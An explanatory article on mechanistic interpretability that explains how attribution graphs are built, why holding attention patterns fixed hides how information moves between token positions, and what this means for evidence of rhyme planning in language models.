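# Why attribution methods struggle to trace computation across token positions

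## How does a language model move information between tokens, and what does an attribution graph record?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its designers write the training procedure, but they don't write the method the trained network uses to compute these probabilities, which is encoded in billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this method by examining the network's internal computations. Since 2025, one of the field's main tools has been the attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt. Most of its nodes represent recognisable concepts that are active inside the model, and its arrows show how strongly one node raises or lowers another node or the output.

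Attribution graphs show that information moved from one place in the text to another, but not why the model moved it. This known gap matters little for some tasks and a great deal for others, such as composing a rhyme, where a model may prepare a word well before writing it. The easiest way to see where the gap comes from is to follow one prompt through a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

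### A prompt inside a transformer

Attribution graphs took their present form in *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The paper studied an 18-layer research model as it completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, each roughly a word long. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. If each word is one token and the colon is another, the prompt has eight positions, from "Fact" to "of".

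At every position the model keeps a separate vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. A layer has two kinds of component, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

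h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)), then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′).

The vector at the top of the network is the sum of the embedding and every component's contributions. This makes attribution possible, because one can ask how much each contribution added to the result.

The model predicts the next token using only the final vector at the last position, "of". It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits to probabilities. So the information that favours "basketball" over "football" must be in the vector at "of" by the top layer, even though the embedding of "of" doesn't contain it.

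An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model applies this operation at each position independently, so the MLP at "of" cannot retrieve information from the vector at "Jordan". MLPs do much of the model's factual recall, but they can only use information already at their position. Even recognising the name requires information from other positions, since "Jordan" has the same embedding in a text about the river.

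### An attention head as two circuits

Attention heads are the only way information moves between token positions. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. A head copies information to a destination position from source positions, which can include the destination itself and any position before it. Elhage and colleagues' central observation is that which positions a head copies from is separable from what information it copies.

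The choice of source comes from the query and key weights, together called the QK circuit. The head multiplies the vector at the destination by a query matrix and the vector at each source by a key matrix, which gives a short query and a set of short keys. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d.

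A high score means that the two vectors match in the respect that this head's parameters pick out. The head then applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for that destination, so that the destination's attention weights sum to one. The attention pattern is the table of these weights for all pairs of positions.

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. If a head at "of" has scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three earlier positions, the weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising the last score from 0 to 4 lowers the weight on the first position to about 47%, although neither its vector nor its score has changed.

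What the head copies depends on the value and output weights, the OV circuit. The value matrix compresses the source vector, often to 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix expands the result to full width again. The head adds to the destination the sum of these transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ.

Once the weights A are given, this is plain linear algebra. All the nonlinearity of a head sits in the step that produces A.

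The separation between the QK and OV circuits causes visible errors in very small models. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, the QK circuit relates the source token to the destination token, and the OV circuit relates the source token to the predicted token. No part of the head handles all three tokens together. Elhage and colleagues note that if one such head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found such errors often. In deeper models, the vectors that a head compares already contain the output of earlier heads and MLPs, so where the head attends can depend on much more than the tokens themselves, and information can reach its destination in several steps.

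### From neurons to features

Knowing where information moves is of little use without knowing what it represents. Neurons, the individual units of an MLP, often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when the model has enough dimensions to represent every concept separately.

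Researchers therefore work with features. A feature, in the sense used here, is a direction in the space of a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that is rarely active and often stands for a recognisable concept. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from that list:

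z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also pushes most entries of z to zero. z is usually at least 32 times as long as h, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs. Because z has so many entries and so few are nonzero at once, each tends to specialise. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. Both the labels and the features deserve some caution. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues, although broad groups of related features are more stable.

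An SAE describes a state of the model, but not how the model got from one state to the next. That step is hard to trace through an MLP because the MLP is nonlinear, so its output cannot be simply divided among its inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP's neurons with sparse features. It has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then be one feature instead of ten, which simplifies the graph.

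The main drawback of cross-layer transcoders is their size. Anthropic's largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one for a 9-billion-parameter open model would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI processor. Much of the work on open models therefore uses per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), for example, used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders generally perform better even at equal parameter count, but not dramatically so.

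### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the transcoder, keep the attention layers unchanged, and call the result a replacement model. It is a rough copy of the original. Their best version for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

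To study a single prompt, researchers build a "local" replacement model. At each position and layer, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, so only linear steps connect one feature to the next. The local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the corrections would produce it however poor the transcoder was.

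The attribution graph represents this local model with four types of node. Token embeddings are the starting points, one for each position. Feature nodes are the transcoder features active on the prompt, and a feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. Error nodes hold the corrections for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Output logits are the end points. The circuit-tracer library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

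An edge represents the direct linear effect of one node on another, with no other feature in between. Its size is the source node's activation times a connection weight specific to the prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold is applied, so the graph fully accounts for each active feature within the local model.

Attribution graphs contain many edges between token positions, even though they leave attention patterns unexplained. A transcoder feature, like the MLP it replaces, takes its input and writes its output at a single position. If a feature at "Jordan" has an edge to the "basketball" logit at "of", attention heads must have carried its output across four positions, because only they can move information between positions. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish residual-direct paths, on which the target picks up what the source wrote into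 the same residual stream, from attention-direct paths, on which the OV circuits of one or more heads transport it first. Every edge between positions consists of attention-direct paths. Its weight is the sum over all of them, so we cannot tell from the weight alone which heads were involved.

In the Jordan example, the graph shows two main routes to the answer. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and runs through features that promote the names of sports in general, which raises the logits for both "basketball" and "football". The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through basketball features, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit. The Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. These edges involve no later MLP, because the OV circuits of some heads convert the representation of Michael Jordan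 directly into a higher logit for "basketball". The graph does not record why those heads attended to "Jordan" from a later position.

### Pruning, errors and tests

With around a hundred active features per position, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. It then adds up the strength of all paths, direct and indirect, from each node to the logits, and keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. A similar step keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. With these settings, which they call arbitrary, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly five-hundredfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds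 of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they usually group similar features by hand into "supernodes" before drawing the simple diagrams in papers. "Michael Jordan" in the account above is one of these groups, and it includes some features that also respond to unrelated things.

Error nodes also limit what a graph can show, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find what had triggered the refusal. The overview by Lindsey and colleagues also reports that error nodes are often too common for the important circuits to be traced. It describes the graphs as "execution traces" because they record what happened on one prompt, and a general algorithm does not follow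 directly from them.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or strengthens or weakens chosen features, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, usually on an altered prompt, to test whether that activation causes a difference in the output.

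Ameisen and colleagues tested the Jordan graph by steering. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group changed the "basketball" logit a great deal and the other group much less, as expected of two parallel routes. Over 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the source feature. This is decent support, but the paper notes that the steering experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do. The experiments were therefore almost certain to confirm direct edges, and mainly tested the indirect effects further along. They could not have detected a case where suppressing a feature would have made a head attend to a different position.

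## Why are attention patterns held fixed, and what is lost?

Fixing attention patterns is an older practice than building attribution graphs. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with a thought experiment about running a model twice on the same text. Every head's attention pattern is recorded on the first run and reused on the second, instead of being computed again. The output doesn't change, since the patterns are the same, but in a model without MLPs the logits are now a linear function of the tokens. This lets researchers first study what a model does given its attention patterns, and leave the harder question of why it has those patterns for later.

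Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended the idea to models with MLPs, which they replaced with transcoders. An early component can affect a later feature through a head by changing what the head copies or where it attends, and together these can have "very nonlinear effects". They therefore treated the attention weights as constants and followed only what the heads copy. Ameisen and colleagues used the same reasoning to build their graphs.

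### The weight of an edge

Take a source feature s at one position and a target feature t in a higher layer, at the same position or a later one. Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to an input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A cross-layer feature has several decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to. The weight of the edge from s to t is

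E(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ e_t · J(ℓ) d_s(ℓ).

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a small change to the residual stream at the source's position, just after layer ℓ, changes the residual stream at the target's position, at the point where the target takes its input.

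An ordinary Jacobian would include every way that change could spread. Ameisen and colleagues compute theirs with stop-gradients, which make the software treat chosen quantities as constants when it takes derivatives. They apply stop-gradients to the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. They hold the MLP outputs constant because an edge should contain only the direct effect, and any path through a later MLP runs through other features, which have their own edges. They hold the attention patterns and denominators constant because these depend nonlinearly on the residual stream.

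The remaining paths run along the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, and through the heads' OV circuits. A head that carries the signal from position j to position i multiplies it by the attention weight A(i, j) and by the head's value and output matrices. Each path contributes the product of its steps, and the Jacobian is the sum of these products over all paths.

If both features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The edge is then the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, and this dot product is the same on every prompt. An edge between positions also includes attention weights, which are specific to the prompt. The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt shows how strongly features at "Jordan" raised the "basketball" logit. But without knowing what determined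 the attention weights, we can't predict whether the same edge would appear in a different sentence.

With these quantities constant, a feature's pre-activation (its total input before the activation threshold) is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s E(s → t).

The target's input vector is the sum of a token embedding and the outputs of all earlier MLPs and heads. Each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors, scaled by their features' activations, plus an error term. Each head output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from other positions, and those vectors are themselves sums of the same kinds of terms. We can keep expanding until only embeddings, features and errors are left. The target's encoder takes a dot product with the total, which equals the sum of its dot products with each of these terms, apart from constant biases.

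The expansion works only because the attention weights are treated as fixed numbers. If we let them vary with the same vectors we are trying to separate, the terms multiply one another and the total no longer splits into one share per source. Hanna and Ameisen note that the direct effects are exact but don't account for how features affect the attention patterns.

Linearity also reduces the computation needed to build the graphs. The software starts with the target's encoder vector and carries it backwards through the network, rather than following each source forward. Passing back through a head turns it into a new vector at the position the head copied from. The dot product of this new vector with a source's decoder vector at that position gives the contribution along that route. One backward pass gives all the edges into a target, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number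 of active features.

### A head with two sources

An invented example shows what we miss by treating attention weights as constants. A head can attend to two earlier positions, with attention scores of 2 for position 1 and 0 for position 2. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Only position 1 has a feature that affects the target. The head's OV circuit converts this "value feature" into 1.0 unit of input, which the attention weight scales to 0.88. The score of 2 comes entirely from a match between one query feature, at the position the head writes to, and one key feature at position 1.

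In the attribution graph, the value feature has an edge of 0.88 to the target, which accounts for all of the target's input. The query and key features have no edge to the target. If we remove the query feature and let the model recompute its attention, both scores become 0, both weights become 0.5, and the target's input falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Removing a feature that has no edge to the target therefore cuts the target's input by more than two fifths. If the target's activation threshold were 0.6, it would switch off.

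An obvious fix is to remove the stop-gradient so that derivatives pass through the softmax, but the features' shares would then add up to more than the target received. Each feature's share would be its activation times the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The first attention weight changes by 0.88 × 0.12, about 0.105, per unit of score. Since the score is 2 and is the product of the query and key features, each of them gets a share of 0.21. The value feature keeps its 0.88, so the shares total 1.30, but the target received only 0.88.

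| Feature | Edge with fixed attention | Share with derivatives through softmax | Fall in the target's input on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value feature | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Query feature | 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Key feature | 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Total | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.64 |

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that this surplus is general. For a single head like this one, it is twice the covariance between the scores and the values, weighted by the attention pattern. It disappears only if scores and values are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when the model computes both from the same vectors. They explain a model's output by its input words rather than by internal features, but they use the same remedy of treating the attention weights as constants. They note that the query side then receives no relevance.

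Their experiments give only modest support for fixing attention as a way to find which inputs matter. In one test on film reviews, they started from an empty text and put the words back in order of estimated relevance. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence in the right answer rises early, which gives a larger area under the confidence curve. On the SST-2 dataset, the area was 0.847 with ordinary derivatives, 0.855 with attention fixed, and 0.907 with only the normalisation fixed. On IMDB, fixing attention alone lowered the area from 0.920 to 0.911. The main argument for fixing attention in attribution graphs is therefore the exact sum.

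Derivatives can also understate a feature's effect when a head attends almost entirely to one position. If the score in the example were 10 instead of 2, the weight on position 1 would be 0.99995, and a slight change in the score would barely move it. The query feature's share would fall below 0.001, yet removing the feature would still halve the target's input. *AtP* (2024), a paper on fast approximations to activation patching, reports many such false negatives, especially among queries and keys.

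Its correction calculates how much each query or key changes the attention weights, then multiplies that change by the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. For all queries and keys together, this extra step takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. In the example, it gives the correct effect of a removal, 0.38, but removal effects don't add up to the target's input either, as the last column of the table shows. The target's input depends jointly on the query, key and value. Removing any one of them destroys much of the effect, so there is no neutral way to divide the credit.

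### Which heads carried the edge

When attention patterns are held fixed, the graphs don't show why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that the graphs also omit which heads carried each edge. An edge's weight is the sum of the heads' contributions, so large contributions can cancel. If one head contributes 0.9 and another −0.8, the weight is 0.1, the same as if a single head had contributed 0.1. Pruning may then delete the edge even though both heads had large effects. Edges between features at the same position can have this problem too, because a head can attend from a position to itself and so may carry part of such an edge.

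The two omissions compound each other. Every head has its own query and key weights, so explaining why information moved requires knowing which head moved it.

Recovering the heads is hard because a signal can take so many routes. At each layer, it can pass through one of H heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives it H + 1 options. Across L layers, this gives roughly (H + 1)^L routes. With 12 heads per layer, there are 2,197 routes across three layers, about 4.8 million across six, and about 23 trillion across twelve. The true number is higher, since a route through several heads can also stop at different positions along the way. Elhage and colleagues describe the same growth by chain length, with the number of possible two-head chains growing with the square of the model's depth and the number of three-head chains with the cube.

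The backward pass that computes an edge avoids this explosion by summing everything at each layer before moving to the next. Because it never lists the individual terms, it can compute the total with little computation, but breaking that total down into its terms still takes a lot.

Cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem, as Kamath and colleagues note, and they may make it worse. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from an embedding to the output took 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. With fewer steps through the same network, each edge tends to span more layers and contain more hidden routes.

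Most of these routes probably have very little effect. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that chains of two heads made little difference to how well the model predicted text, but they expected such chains to matter more in larger models. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might pick out the important routes.

Dunefsky and colleagues did something close to this in their earlier graphs. Their algorithm works backwards from a feature one component at a time and treats attention heads as nodes, so a reader can see which heads a path goes through. But it keeps only the strongest paths at each step, so the graph omits any path that looks weak at an early step, even if many such paths together have a large effect. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, the edges include every route but don't identify the heads.

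### Where the omission matters

Ameisen and colleagues defend holding attention patterns fixed because it makes attribution a well-defined calculation, and because they chose case studies in which the patterns were not central to the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues add that knowing what heads copy is very informative by itself. Both points are reasonable. In the Michael Jordan prompt, some heads at the end of the sentence unsurprisingly attend to the name. The interesting part is how the model gets from the athlete to the sport, and the graph shows something about that.

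Case studies chosen in this way don't show how often the method works, though. Ameisen and colleagues found many other cases in which fixed attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Their examples include repeating a name from earlier in the text and choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question, where the graph shows that the model copied the answer but not how it found which answer to copy. They describe the name-repeating case as arguably a step backwards, since older methods could explain it. They don't estimate the share of prompts affected, but they suspect that attention is central in a wide variety of them.

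Even a successful graph can have a gap of this kind. In another of their case studies, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, but in the graph "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns. The graph can't confirm this, because a word that only affected where heads attended would look the same as a word that made no difference. A missing edge is therefore much weaker evidence that a word had no effect than a strong edge is that it had one.

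Users of the method have mostly accepted the restriction. Hanna and colleagues' paper on the circuit-tracer library warns that transcoder circuits often fail to capture features relevant to attention. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an extension that explains attention scores by pairs of features, but fixed patterns remained common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fixes them in models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. It cites tractability, as did the earlier work on language models, and leaves explaining attention to future work as a separate and harder problem.

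### What a steering test can check

The example with two sources shows why steering can't reveal this omission if attention stays fixed. Suppose a researcher suppresses the query feature but keeps the attention weights at 0.88 and 0.12. The target still receives 0.88. This matches the graph's prediction of no effect, so the test appears to confirm that the query feature is irrelevant. If attention had been free to change, the same intervention would have lowered the target's input to 0.50.

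It still makes sense to run the experiment with fixed attention patterns, because this tests only what the graph represents, namely what heads copy and how features respond. If attention could change too, a mismatch might come from a wrong edge or from a head that had started attending elsewhere, and the experimenter couldn't easily tell which.

Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effects of ablation. They removed each feature in each graph in turn and measured how much later features changed relative to their original activation. During each removal, they held the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a window of three layers, so that the intervention couldn't trigger further changes inside the window. They then compared the size of the change with the total influence along all paths in the graph. A rank correlation measures whether the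 graph orders effects correctly, but not whether it gets their sizes right. The comparison also ignored sign, so it didn't test whether the graph distinguishes features that excite a target from features that suppress it.

A stricter test made the same change to the activations of the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how the change spread through each. One layer later, the two resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4 (0 means a perfect match). The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very inaccurate, and larger transcoders did worse on size.

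Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation layers cause the discrepancy between the local model and the original. In the original model, a larger activation vector also increases the normalisation denominator, which dampens the change. The local model holds the denominator constant, so it lacks this dampening. Whatever the cause, short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

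They kept the original model's attention patterns fixed in this test too, so the growing error does not come from changes in attention. Any error from such changes would add to it, and none of these validation figures measures how large that additional error would be.

One could measure it by running every ablation twice, once with fixed patterns and once with recomputed ones. The difference would be the part of a feature's effect that passes through attention, 0.38 in the example. Kamath and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku while steering the inputs to a chosen set of heads. When they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. Their explanation is that when the other heads' patterns can change, some heads in later layers start attending to the relevant position and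 make up for those that have stopped.

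## Why does planning depend on information crossing positions?

A language model writes one token at a time and predicts each token from the vector at a single position. Suppose it selects a rhyme word at the end of one line but doesn't write it until the end of the next. Until then, the choice exists only in the model's internal state at earlier positions. It can affect the later word through attention heads that copy it forward, or by changing the words in between, which the model then processes as input. An attribution graph that holds attention patterns fixed does not fully explain either route.

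### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two causal conditions, both of which a model must meet. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent Austin at the position of "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". If so, the model is planning forward but probably not backward, because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

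In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) let the planned item be either a specific word or a property of a later word, such as the sound "-ight". A model could then prepare for a rhyme before choosing between "night" and "light". They call planning successful only if the representation of the planned item helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

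Instead of planning, the model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Both strategies can produce a good couplet, so a good couplet is not evidence of planning.

### Why decoding a future word doesn't show planning

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue that a probe can predict a word the model will write eight tokens later even if the model has not planned it. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict the later numbers, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

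They also tested the objection. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, every model they tested switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original. The first sentence was still in the prompt, so the models could presumably work out a suitable animal from it when they needed one.

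With rhymes too, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. In all three model families, the probes' advantage at this position over the next one was clearest in the largest model. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break, in all layers, with the state from a poem that called for another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B used the other rhyme in 67% of the new lines, compared with at most 7% for any of the other 13 models.

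One possible explanation is passive accumulation. If attention heads at the line break attend strongly to the rhyme word, information about the rhyme will end up there even if no later position retrieves it.

There are at least three possible reasons why a model would hold information that it doesn't need yet. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will help at a later one. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token also happen to be useful later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that it learned for one position can also appear at another where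 it has no use.

Of these, only pre-caching resembles planning, and a model learns it through attention. When the model predicts a token badly, a training signal passes back through the attention heads to the earlier positions they attended to, and adjusts what the model computes there to suit that token. Wu, Morris and Levine blocked this signal, a method they call myopic training. Their results suggested that small models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching, but that it matters more in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues used the same method on an artificial task that needs two attention layers in sequence, the first preparing information for the second, and found that models trained this way could not learn it.

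### The "grab it" couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the first causal evidence that a language model plans its rhymes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise by combining features for the rhyme and the subject at the end of the line. Features at "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These candidate features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position before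 the rhyme, which raised the output for "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model. They kept the words of the second line fixed, changed features at the line break, and measured the probability of the last word. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme sound, or injecting others, strongly affected that probability. In a second experiment, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

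To test for backward planning, the researchers computed a second graph for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break were also active in this graph, and they promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited "habit". They also let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, it could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes both the ending and the structure leading up to it.

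Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The injected word overrode the rhyme, but "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to it naturally. One of the lines they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

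These results don't show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

Not all models treat the couplet this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promote a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change some word in between, and remove the later word. They found no feature that met these criteria and concluded that the model improvised, since the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final token. However, this test would have missed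 a plan that their sparse autoencoders failed to capture.

### Gathering, reading and timing

For a plan like Haiku's to work, attention must bring the rhyme cue to the line break, where the plan forms, and let later positions read the plan from there. Something must also ensure that the plan affects the right words, since a model that wrote "rabbit" as soon as the feature became active would ruin the line.

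A line break has the same embedding in every text, so its vector contains no information about the rhyme at first. Attention heads must copy that information from the end of the first line, either directly or through positions in between. The attribution graph shows what they copied, because it has a path from the features at "it", the line's last word, to the rhyme and candidate features. It doesn't show why the heads attended to "it" rather than "carrot".

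Several rules could produce the same graph. A head might always attend to the last word before a line break, attend to a feature that marks the end of a line of verse, or respond to the rhyme scheme. All three rules pick "it" in this couplet, but they differ in a poem where alternate lines rhyme. The third line of such a poem has to rhyme with the first, so a head that always attended to the nearest line ending would retrieve the wrong sound. We can't predict from the couplet's graph which line ending the head would use.

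This kind of gathering also happens outside poetry. Lindsey and colleagues found "harmful request" features on the line breaks that follow a user's request, and they report that models often store important information on punctuation.

While the model writes the second line, heads at later positions must attend back to the line break to use "rabbit". In the graph, this appears as an edge from the candidate features at the line break to the "say rabbit" features near the end. The edge is informative because heads at the end of the line could instead have attended directly to "it" and found a rhyme only then. Ma and Rui conclude that most of the models they tested do rely on the rhyme word itself throughout. A graph can help distinguish a planned rhyme from an improvised one by showing which position the information came from.

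The graph doesn't show why the attention heads attend to the line break. Some features at the end of the second line must have contributed to the query, and some at the line break to the key. The key features might be the "rabbit" features themselves, or they might only mark a line break in a poem, and the fixed-attention graph is the same either way. If they are the "rabbit" features, suppressing "rabbit" would also weaken the attention to the line break. If they only mark the line break, the heads would still attend there and copy whatever other features are there.

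Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem in the same paper when they asked Haiku in French for the opposite of "small" and traced how features for antonyms led to features for "large". A crucial part of this influence seemed to come from changing where attention heads attended, and they describe that part as "invisible to our current approach".

**Timing the reading.** The features at the line break remain available for the whole of the second line, so their presence doesn't explain why they promote "rabbit" at one word and not at another. For a single head, the contribution of a "rabbit" feature at the line break n to a target feature at a later position i is

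contribution(i) = A(i, n) · a · (e_t · W_O W_V d).

Here a is the "rabbit" feature's activation, d is its decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. A transformer doesn't change an earlier position's state as it generates later tokens, so a stays the same throughout the line. The vectors and weight matrices are fixed parts of the trained networks. Apart from normalisation, the attention weight A(i, n) is the only quantity in the formula that can vary from word to word.

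Suppose the other terms multiply to 10. With an attention weight of 0.02 at "His", the target receives 0.2 from the plan. With a weight of 0.6 at "starving", it receives 6, and a graph computed there would show an edge of 6 from "rabbit". A feature for "this line is nearly over" may have raised the weight from 0.02 to 0.6, but the graph would have no edge for that effect, so the feature could look irrelevant to the rhyme.

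A model could also control when the plan takes effect without changing its attention. If the weight were 0.6 at every word, the target would always receive 6. With an activation threshold of 8, the target would stay off until a local cue near the end of the line added another 3. This kind of timing does appear in the graph, because the plan and the cue both have edges to the target.

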